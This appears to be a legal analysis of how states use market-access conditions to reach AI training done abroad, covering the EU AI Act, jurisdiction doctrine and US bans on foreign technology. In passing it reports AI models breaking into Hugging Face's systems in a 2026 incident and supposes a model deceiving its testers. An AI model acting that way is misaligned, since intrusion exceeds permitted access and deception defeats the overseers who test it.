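# Market-Access Conditions as Indirect Regulation of AI Training Abroad

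## How a condition on sales can reach conduct abroad

A market-access condition is a rule that lets companies sell, host or list a product or service in a state only if they meet certain requirements. Many of these conditions apply only to the product itself, such as a seat belt requirement, which a state can check by inspecting the car. Process-based conditions depend on how a product is made, even if the finished product is no different from its rivals. A ban on cosmetics tested on animals is process-based because it depends on how the maker tested them, which an inspector cannot tell from the cosmetics themselves. Origin-based conditions exclude a product because of who made it or the country where it was made.

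A government that applies a process-based condition at its own border has to judge what happened in a factory, forest or data centre in another country, where it has no authority to inspect. This makes such conditions useful to governments that want to influence conduct they cannot control, and explains why the affected countries' governments tend to resent them.

Legislatures did not have AI training in mind when they wrote the older rules. Suppose that State A orders a developer to stop a training run, the computation that produces a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The developer moves the run to State B, which does not object, and finishes it there. State A then forbids anyone to sell, host or list the model on its territory. A run that one state has ordered stopped and that continues or restarts elsewhere is a halted run, and a model that a state forbids in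 this way is a barred model. Without sending anyone to State B, State A has made the completed run worth less, and a developer that expected the ban might never have moved the work. Has State A regulated training in State B, and if so, on what authority?

### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to obey, usually through the police. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of courts to apply the law to a case. As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* (updated in 2025) explains, different international rules govern each kind.

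The starting point is the territorial principle, under which only the state itself makes and enforces law on its territory. Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality?*, cites Max Huber's 1928 arbitral award as the classic statement of this principle. Huber described sovereignty over territory as an exclusive right to carry out the activities of a state there. The principle is much firmer for enforcement than for lawmaking, and the standard authority for this difference is a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

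On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

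France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges sided with Turkey. They held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to acts abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions, but that without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". They found no prohibition that covered Demons, partly because the effects of his alleged offence had fallen on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory. It also mattered in practice that Turkey arrested him in Constantinople, so it applied its law to an act on the high seas but enforced it only on its own territory.

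Lawyers now state the permissive part of the *Lotus* judgment more cautiously. Under the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an American summary on which the Transnational Litigation Blog relies, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Territory is the clearest connection. A state may also rely on the substantial domestic effects of foreign conduct, the nationality of the person acting or of the victim, or a threat to its own security. For a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, it needs no particular connection.

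Under the bases of jurisdiction listed above, State A may have more authority over the run in State B than one would first think. If the developer is A's own company, nationality might support a law that forbids it to finish the run anywhere. If the finished model would cause substantial harm in A, effects might support such a law too. A plainly has no power to send officers into B's data centre to switch off the machines. B also has jurisdiction, and customary international law has no rule of priority when two states claim authority over the same conduct, so A has no right to have its view prevail. Under an earlier edition of the Restatement, states had to weigh their interests against those of other states, but the fourth edition dropped this requirement because state practice did not support it.

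A market-access condition is attractive because a state can enforce it entirely at home. Customs officers, regulators and courts in State A deal with a seller, host or shop in A's territory, and the foreign conduct matters only as a fact they have to establish.

### Territorial extension

Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, distinguishes extraterritorial jurisdiction from territorial extension. A state claims extraterritorial jurisdiction when it regulates conduct abroad that has no territorial link to it. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, forbids American citizens to bribe foreign officials even if everything happens overseas, relying on the briber's citizenship as the link. Territorial extension occurs when a rule requires a territorial link, such as a sale, but takes account of conduct abroad once it applies.

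The 2015 *Zuchtvieh-Export* case, a dispute about cattle exports, shows how this works. EU law sets welfare standards for animals on long journeys. As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* recounts, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these standards apply to the whole trip, including the stretch through other countries, if the journey begins in the Union. The departure is the territorial link. The judges also held that if the standards conflict with foreign law, the authority at the place of departure may accept a realistic plan that gives the animals equivalent protection.

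A market-access condition has the same structure, but it applies to a sale instead of a departure. State A asks how the developer trained the model in B only because someone wants to offer the model in A. If no one does, A's rule does not apply, and the developer has not broken A's law by finishing the training run in B, leaving aside any breach of the original order.

The boundary is less clear than the two definitions suggest. In a companion article, *The new EU "extraterritoriality"* (2014), Scott found newer triggers in EU financial regulation that are neither clearly territorial nor clearly extraterritorial. She noted that such laws usually contain "safety valves", provisions that prevent overreach and help states cooperate, and argued that these should count in assessing a law's legality. Competition law is also hard to classify. In a 2017 ruling involving the chipmaker Intel, the EU's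 court accepted that the Union may apply its competition rules to conduct abroad if an immediate and substantial effect in the Union is foreseeable. An effect is a kind of link, but it can arise without anyone entering the market. If State A outlawed every dangerous training run in the world because of possible harm to its citizens, it would be relying on effects and claiming far more authority than it would by barring sales.

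The difference also matters in American courts, which presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does. In *Morrison* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a domestic purchase or sale of securities was enough to bring the main securities-fraud provision into play, wherever the fraud took place. In *Abitron* (2023) five of the nine justices went further and required that the conduct relevant to a statute's focus take place in the United States. A statute forbidding the sale of barred models in America should easily pass that test, but one that punished the foreign training would need clear words from Congress. By contrast, Scott concludes that "no presumption against extraterritorial extension operates in EU law" (quoted on the Transnational Litigation Blog).

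### Is the territorial link more than a formality?

Ryngaert argues that the EU relies on territory in name, while the real object of its rules lies elsewhere. Some conditions protect people inside the Union, as health and safety rules do. Others address problems that no state regulates well enough, such as greenhouse gases or illegal fishing, and there the sale or the landing is merely a "hook" for regulating conduct elsewhere. Companies then change their production everywhere to keep the European market, and the strictest law displaces the laws of countries with an equal or stronger connection to the activity. On his account, territory used to shield states from interference by others but has become a way of exporting law.

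The natural defence of such conditions is that a foreign company chooses whether to do business in the EU and accepts the rules if it does. The EU's court used similar reasoning in 2011 when it upheld a charge on emissions from foreign airlines' flights. Ryngaert objects that airlines "hardly have the choice" to avoid a market as important as the Union.

The reply correctly distinguishes the condition from a prohibition on training, since State A neither fines nor arrests a developer that stays out. But it does not answer Ryngaert's question, which is whether the territorial link still divides authority between states in any useful way. The pressure the condition exerts depends on the size of the market, so the objection is strongest in the cases where the condition works. A developer that expects a third of its income from State A is in the airlines' position, while one that expects a hundredth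 can finish the training run and accept the loss.

Ryngaert partly defends the practice. He writes that European rules often enforce international values that no global body enforces, and that they often defer to foreign law that gives equivalent protection or even adopt the foreign state's own definition of what is illegal. A state that behaves like this could be acting on behalf of the international community. This defence would fit State A best if many states had agreed that runs of this kind are too dangerous, because A would then be giving effect to a shared standard. If A alone decided on the halt, it is enforcing its own order at its own border, and it has to base any appeal to the common good on the danger itself.

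That appeal has a further difficulty. Marzal (2024), in *The territorial reach of European Union law*, points out that if the EU's goals were truly universal, its laws ought to have no territorial limits, yet they do. His example is a 2019 dispute over whether Google must remove links to personal information from its search results worldwide or only in Europe. The EU's court said that the legislature had the power to require worldwide removal but had not chosen to. Marzal concludes that a legal order also marks out a particular community whose relations it claims to govern. State A would face the same tension. If it bars the model because the weights endanger A's residents, it needs evidence about the model. If it bars the model because the training run endangered everyone, a ban on sales in A leaves most of the danger in place and makes sense mainly as a way to discourage the next run.

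Developers may also face conflicting laws from two governments. Ryngaert imagines European mining and oil companies whose home law requires them to publish payments to foreign governments while the foreign law forbids publication. Similarly, one state could demand training records that another treats as confidential. Ryngaert lists four ways to resolve such conflicts: one regulator backs down, the regulators recognise each other's rules as equivalent, the rules converge, or the states agree a common minimum by treaty.

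### The Brussels effect

Some rules spread abroad without any legal claim over foreign conduct. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, popularised the name "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global standards because of the size of the European market. A firm that wants to sell in Europe must follow the European rule there, and if making separate versions of its product costs more than making one, it follows the rule everywhere. *The global reach of EU law* (Scott 2019) lists this effect separately from extraterritorial application and territorial extension. The distinction makes sense because the effect comes from companies' commercial decisions and can follow from an ordinary product standard that doesn't mention events abroad.

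Whether a condition on sales affects AI products abroad depends on which part of the product it regulates. A developer can add a filter or label for one country at little cost, so a rule about filters need not change the product elsewhere. But a developer typically trains a large model once, at great expense, and serves every market from the same weights. A rule on how developers must train every model sold in State A could therefore affect the model they sell everywhere.

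A bar on one halted run works differently, because the developer cannot comply by adjusting a model whose weights came from that run. The developer can give up the model, give up State A's market, or train a second model for State A and sell the barred one elsewhere. Selling it elsewhere is a form of leakage, in which the forbidden activity continues for markets that do not forbid it. Any condition that one state imposes alone has this weakness.

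### How a model travels to its users

During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored in files small enough to copy onto a few drives or send over the internet. Developers also save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, so that a run can restart after a fault. If State A stopped a run, the developer could therefore send the latest checkpoint to State B and continue there, or send only the code and data and start again. The finished models might behave alike, but only the one continued from the checkpoint would contain computation done in State A.

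The model can reach users in State A from State B in several ways, and each gives State A a different party to regulate. The simplest is for the developer to keep the weights on its own servers abroad and sell access through a website, an app or a programming interface that other companies build into their products. State A can order the developer's local subsidiary to refuse requests from users in State A, or stop local businesses from paying for the service, though a determined user may disguise their location. The developer may instead license the model to a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centres for its customers. Large cloud companies usually have offices and assets in many countries, so they are easier to regulate than a developer that has left. An app store is easier still, because its operator can remove an app from the listings in a single country, although this does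 not block access through a browser.

With open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run, there may be no seller to regulate. State A can order websites on its territory to take the files down and forbid local companies to use them, but copies on private machines will remain. Internal deployment is even harder to reach, because a developer that uses the model only within its own organisation in State B, perhaps to write software or help build its next model, sells nothing to which a condition could apply. The developer's products may still enter State A, and a rule-maker would then have to decide whether to bar a program written by a barred model, or a second model trained on its answers.

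### Five questions for every case

States have attached such conditions to goods and services for decades. The rules differ in ways that matter for State A, and asking the same five questions about each rule shows these differences.

1. What triggers the rule? It may be a sale, an import, a stock-exchange listing, a landing at an airport or the use of a service. Whatever falls outside the trigger escapes, as internal deployment would escape a rule about sales.
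2. What must somebody prove? A rule can depend on a property of the product, on the way its maker produced it, on a breach of another state's law, or merely on the producer's name or country. State A would have to connect a particular set of weights to a particular run, and nothing in the weights need show where the computation took place.
3. Who bears the burden of proof? If the regulator does, a lack of evidence from State B lets the model in. If the seller does, the same lack of evidence keeps it out, including models that no halted run produced.
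4. What is the sanction? Refusing entry to one product costs a firm much less than excluding the whole firm, and a charge at the border lets a firm pay and carry on. Fines and criminal penalties need a defendant within reach.
5. How did firms and states respond? Firms may change their practice everywhere, run a separate line for the strict market, or leave. Foreign governments may copy the rule, challenge it under world trade law, retaliate, or order their companies to disobey it.

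## The EU AI Act and models trained outside the Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules on general-purpose AI models matter most for training runs abroad. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the model together with the software that lets people and other programs use it. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

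In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, mainly by postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff, and giving the AI Office new powers over some systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out that the core requirements did not change. Articles 51 to 55, on general-purpose models, still read as they did in 2024, as do the parts of Article 2 that decide whether the Act applies to a foreign developer.

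### How a sale in Europe binds a foreign developer

Under Article 2, the Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The territorial link is therefore the supply of the model, as in the rules that Scott calls territorial extension, and the Act applies regardless of where the model was trained.

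Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the examples of supply that the Commission gave in its guidelines of July 2025. They include offering a model through a programming interface, a web page, an app store or a cloud service, and uploading the weights to a public repository. A Californian developer that sells access over the internet to a firm in Lyon has thus placed its model on the Union market, although the weights never leave its own servers. A developer that publishes open weights has also placed its model on the market, so somebody is responsible for them under the Act.

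A developer may also choose to keep its model out of the Union. Under the guidelines, if it has clearly excluded the Union from the model's distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a product for Europe, that company becomes the model's provider. It has to document a training run it took no part in. Few companies could do this without the developer's help, which gives them a good reason to choose a different model.

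Before placing a model on the market, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54 the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the role and tell the Office why. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026) warns foreign firms that the job involves more than passing on messages and brings extra governance costs and liability. The Commission benefits because someone in the Union holds records about training that happened elsewhere.

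### Which duties look back at training

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of these duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025).

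The documentation required by Annex XI of the Act covers the training methods, the main design choices, the origin of the data, the amount of computation, the training time and the energy consumption. The Commission can therefore learn a good deal about a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi without going there. But the Annex does not list the location of the data centre or any order that another government has made against the run. The entry on computation ends with "other relevant details related to the training", and a regulator could argue that this includes a halt to the run, though the wording suggests technical facts.

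The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The count is cumulative and includes pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Moving a run to another country therefore does not reset it. If a developer used 7 × 10^24 operations in State A before the halt, then continued from the same checkpoint in State B and used another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its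 capabilities.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, the legislature expected them to know before training ends, and the guidelines tell them to estimate the computation before the main run starts. In principle, then, a company could have to notify the Commission of a training run outside the Union while it is still under way. However, this assumes that the developer already plans to sell in Europe. One that decides to do so only after the run can plausibly claim that it had nothing to report until then.

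Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce risks to the Union, whether these stem from the model's development or arise after its release. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run and continues through all later development and use, and that the provider's obligations apply throughout. Under the guidelines, further training by the same provider after that run belongs to the same model. If a run is halted in State A and the developer continues from its checkpoint in State B, the model is still in the life cycle that began in State A, and its documentation should cover the computation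 done there. If the developer starts again in State B with only its code and data, it begins a new pre-training run, and the documentation no longer covers the abandoned one.

The Commission has also approved a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how a provider can meet its duties. Its safety chapter, quoted in Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), commits signatories to assess systemic risks along the entire life cycle and to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that those risks are acceptable. This is the closest the Act's system comes to a rule for stopping a training run, but the company makes that judgement itself, and no foreign government's decision binds it to stop.

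### Copyright and the place of training

The copyright policy requirement is the clearest case of a duty that reaches conduct abroad. EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has opted out. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with Union copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting these opt-outs. It does not specify where the copying must take place for this requirement to apply.

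Under Recital 106 of the EU AI Act, every provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market should comply with the Act's copyright obligation, regardless of the jurisdiction in which the training took place. The stated aim is a "level playing field" in which no provider gains an advantage in the Union by applying lower copyright standards than the Union's own. Otherwise, if a French developer left out every newspaper that had opted out while a competitor abroad copied them all, the competitor might end up with a better model at lower cost and sell it in France.

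João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying on its own territory, so a developer that copies French newspapers on servers in a country that permits it does not infringe French copyright by doing so. Union copyright law never applied to that copying, so it is hard to see what complying with it could mean. The objection is stronger because the recital, unlike Article 53, is not binding. Pistillo, writing about other parts of the Act, cites rulings in which the EU's court held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot justify departing from it.

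Article 53 requires a provider that wants to sell in Europe to have a policy, which can include honouring opt-outs everywhere. It gives a newspaper no claim for damages over copies made abroad. If it made the foreign copying an infringement, Quintais would be right that a recital cannot extend copyright in this way. The better reading seems to be that the Union uses a standard from its copyright law as a condition of sale, much as it applies its animal welfare standards to the foreign part of a journey that began in Europe. This reading leaves unsettled what "comply" means for copying that was lawful where it happened.

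The Commission has been cautious about training that is already complete. Providers that placed their models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the guidelines, they need not retrain those models, or make them unlearn particular works, where they cannot undo what they did, but they must disclose and justify the gap in compliance. The Commission has therefore accepted an explanation from some providers when it could have required a different model, even in the one area where the Act plainly reaches training abroad.

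### Models that stay inside the company

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion covers training itself, so a developer that trains a model abroad and never uses it has no duties under the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a developer that uses its model internally without releasing it.

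The preamble and the guidelines suggest that only some internal uses of a model trigger the Act's duties. Under recital 97, the duties on models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when it is used in internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens the developer's job applicants in Dublin would count. It is less clear whether a model that writes code for the developer's next product is "essential" to it.

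Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers four ways to bring internal use within the Act:

- Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union", so giving staff in a European office an internal tool might be enough.
- Placing on the market might include making a system available for the provider's own business. Another EU regulation defines commercial activity in this way. Pistillo admits that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two triggers.
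- The Act applies to deployers, meaning users of AI systems, that are located in the Union. European employees who use a tool their company built overseas could make the company a deployer.
- The Act also applies to providers and deployers abroad if the output of their system "is used in the Union". A company might run a research system in another country and send the results to its engineers in Europe.

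He then tests these against three objections. One is that Article 2 mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. He also cites recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into a system and puts that system into service. He adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker models and exempt the most capable ones.

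Another objection comes from Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a provider develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company might claim that automated AI research qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour would be exempt, but a system that improves the company's training methods would not. He concedes that size is a poor guide, since scientific research can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider, and that purpose is too if discoveries later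 feed into products.

The third objection rests on the exclusion in Article 2(8). Pistillo answers that it applies only before any deployment, so it stops protecting a developer once its staff start using the model for their work. He leaves open which steps of training the exclusion covers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was one it used only for internal research. After the incident, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

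The incident shows why internal models matter for safety, but it doesn't settle the legal dispute. Article 2 does not list harm in Europe as a ground for applying the Act. Recital 22 explains that the rule on output covers output the company intends for use in the Union, and a break-in by a runaway model would hardly qualify. Slaughter and May describe the boundary between intended and incidental use as uncertain.

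Pistillo's case is persuasive for a company with engineers in Paris or Dublin who use the unreleased model every day. It does not help State A much, because none of the four readings covers a developer that finishes a halted run in State B, has no European staff and sends no output to Europe. Every reading Pistillo defends requires some such link to Europe, and he notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear.

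### When another company changes the model

When one company modifies a general-purpose model that another company trained, the Commission's guidelines base responsibility for the modified model on computation. The modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If it cannot know or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the original developer usually remains the provider.

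Under recital 109, a company that modifies a model enough to become a provider has duties only for its modification. It can add its own changes and data sources to the existing documentation. For example, a developer in State B might complete a halted run and license the model to a European firm, which fine-tunes it lightly and rebrands it. The model is still the one from the halted run, and the developer is still its provider. If the firm's fine-tuning used more than a third of the original computation, the firm would become a provider itself, but it would not have to account for the earlier training beyond what the existing documents cover.

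The one-third rule was designed for finished models. If a company bought an incomplete checkpoint, finished the training and sold the result under its own name, it would be the provider under the ordinary definition, however little computation it had added.

### Information, evaluation and withdrawal

The Commission can examine general-purpose models without sending officials into a foreign data centre. Under Article 91, it can demand documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

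Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the next step, in which the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations. The Commission may also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently disregards such a request, breaks its duties under the Act, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

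The 2026 amendments add to these powers where the same company or corporate group built both the model and the system on top of it, as with most well-known chatbots. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most such systems. It can order access to them, prohibit or withdraw them, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its officials may also enter and seal business premises, but only those "located in the Union", in keeping with the *Lotus* judgment.

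### A model that another state tried to stop

The Act does not let the Commission bar a model because another state halted its training. The provider's duties refer to Union law and to risks in the Union. No article requires the training to have been lawful where it took place, and the Act has no procedure for recognising a foreign order. A developer that finished a halted run in another country, documented it properly and kept the risks under control could sell the model in the Union.

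The last part of Article 93 probably does not supply the missing power. Its only condition for requesting a model's withdrawal is that the request be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission still has to show what the withdrawal is necessary for. The natural candidates are in the earlier parts of the article, a breach of the provider's duties or a serious risk. If the Commission withdrew a compliant and apparently safe model merely out of respect for State A's order, a court would probably ask which purpose of the Act the decision served.

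The foreign order could still matter as evidence. Suppose State A stopped the run because the model had deceived its testers. The Commission could demand the developer's test results, evaluate the finished model and, if it found the same behaviour, request mitigation or withdrawal. It would then be acting on its own findings. If State A had instead stopped it because the developer lacked a licence for a run of that size, the Commission might find nothing wrong with the model. The Commission could also act if the developer left the computation done before the halt out of its documentation.

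The Act divides the burden of proof in a way that would suit State A. The provider must produce the records, and failing to do so is a breach, so the Commission does not need State B's help to establish the basic facts about a training run. But it must substantiate a systemic risk before it can demand that the provider mitigate that risk.

The July 2026 amendments show how the Union legislates when it excludes a product outright. They prohibit placing on the market systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not intended to produce such material, the ban depends on whether its design, training or other features make that output reasonably foreseeable and whether it has adequate safeguards. Training therefore matters as a cause of what the system does. The preamble adds that the ban should not prevent providers from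 developing the technical capability. A ban on models from halted training runs would instead exclude a model because of how it was made.

### First enforcement and the reaction abroad

On 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

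The copyright requests are more revealing about training abroad, because they enforce a duty to disclose how a company made its model, wherever it was trained. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and they show that the Commission is willing to ask for information, but not yet that it would take a major model off the market.

Most large Western developers had signed the Code of Practice by the time its duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Under the 2026 amendments the Commission can no longer make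 a code binding on everyone through an implementing act, so signing remains voluntary.

Some companies have kept products out of Europe, but the AI Act is rarely the clear reason. Apple delayed its AI features there in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, and released most of them the following year. Meta withheld its models that handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, while it was in dispute with European data protection authorities over training on users' posts. Its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the models but allowed them to use products that others had built with them.

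Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, is a less clear example. *Týden s technologiemi*, the technology column of the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reported European displeasure that Anthropic was refusing to give the region's firms access. However, Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU* presents the restriction to selected partners as a safety measure of the kind that European guidance on systemic risk recommends. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping a model from a market out of caution or in protest against regulation.

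The American government has objected more forcefully. In a memorandum of February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. He repeated the threat that August and again in September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the American market, including the AI developer Mistral. These threats were responses to the EU's digital rules in general, and a ban on an American company's flagship model would be a much greater provocation than a fine.

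Sources disagree on whether the pressure has worked. Hospodářské noviny described the postponement of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months as a retreat under American pressure. The amending regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. Both explanations may be true. The postponement did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

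## United States limits on foreign technology, AI models and cloud computing

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so a foreign developer can offer a model there without documenting its training for a federal regulator. However, the government can use national security powers to shut a supplier out of the market. These powers are origin-based conditions because they depend on where a product or its maker comes from.

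### Foreign software and connected cars

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, allows the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions in foreign information and communications technology. The department must find that the technology was designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a person or company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia.

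In June 2024 the department issued its first full ban under the order, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the department's export controls, gave its reasons in a *Final Determination* (2024). Russian law obliges Kaspersky to cooperate with the FSB, Russia's security service, and the company did not dispute this. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer and receives constant updates, so the Russian government could use it to copy files, install malware or leave chosen customers unprotected. The bureau did not need to find that any of this had happened.

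Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have access and that most of the software's design happens outside the United States. Nothing short of cutting its American business off from the rest of the company would have satisfied the government.

From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September it could no longer send updates to existing customers, and nobody could resell the software or build it into other products, including those sold under another brand. The resale ban applies "in the United States or by U.S. persons", so it also binds Americans abroad on the basis of nationality, which goes further than a condition on domestic sales. Violators face civil penalties, and criminal ones if they act wilfully. The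 process took nearly three years from the Justice Department's first request.

In January 2025 the bureau applied the same power to a class of products, connected cars. According to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Finalizes Rule on Connected Vehicles* (2025), the rule covers hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, and software for automated driving, if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. Carmakers with a sufficient connection to either country may not sell new connected cars containing such parts, even cars they assemble in America, Automotive Dive reported. The rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), took effect on 17 March 2025. As issued, it bans the software from model year 2027 and the hardware from model year 2030.

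Certain importers and manufacturers must file an annual Declaration of Conformity certifying that they comply. They can also apply for permission to make an otherwise prohibited transaction, or ask the bureau whether the rule covers a planned one. A carmaker therefore has to know who wrote the software inside a part that came from a supplier's supplier. This is a heavier burden than the Kaspersky ban placed on ordinary buyers, who only had to recognise the company's name.

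### Chinese AI models

The federal government has so far restricted Chinese models mainly in its own systems. In late July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and third-party services that use them. It made the order public on 19 October. The order also bars agencies from buying these products and services, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* reports that agencies had 60 days to request an exception and that the order does not apply to Defense Department agencies. However, MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026) says the Pentagon and some other agencies already banned Chinese models from their systems.

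The department worried mainly that employees or contractors would type sensitive information into DeepSeek's service, whose servers are in China. It added that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. The first concern is strong for DeepSeek's own app but much weaker for an American company's product that runs the open weights on American servers, because the prompts need not leave the country. Only the second concern clearly supports removing those products, and an agency could test the models for such weaknesses.

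Some members of Congress want to go further. The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in 2025, would keep AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies generally. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, also proposed in 2025, would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Some state attorneys general have also urged Congress to ban Chinese models from all government devices.

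The October notice left private companies free to use DeepSeek, but lawyers and analysts had spent much of the year discussing a wider executive order. MacCarthy cites five possible routes listed by the analyst Paul Triolo. The president could restrict government purchasing, put pressure on federal contractors, limit a ban to critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, invoke the supply-chain order that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky, or declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

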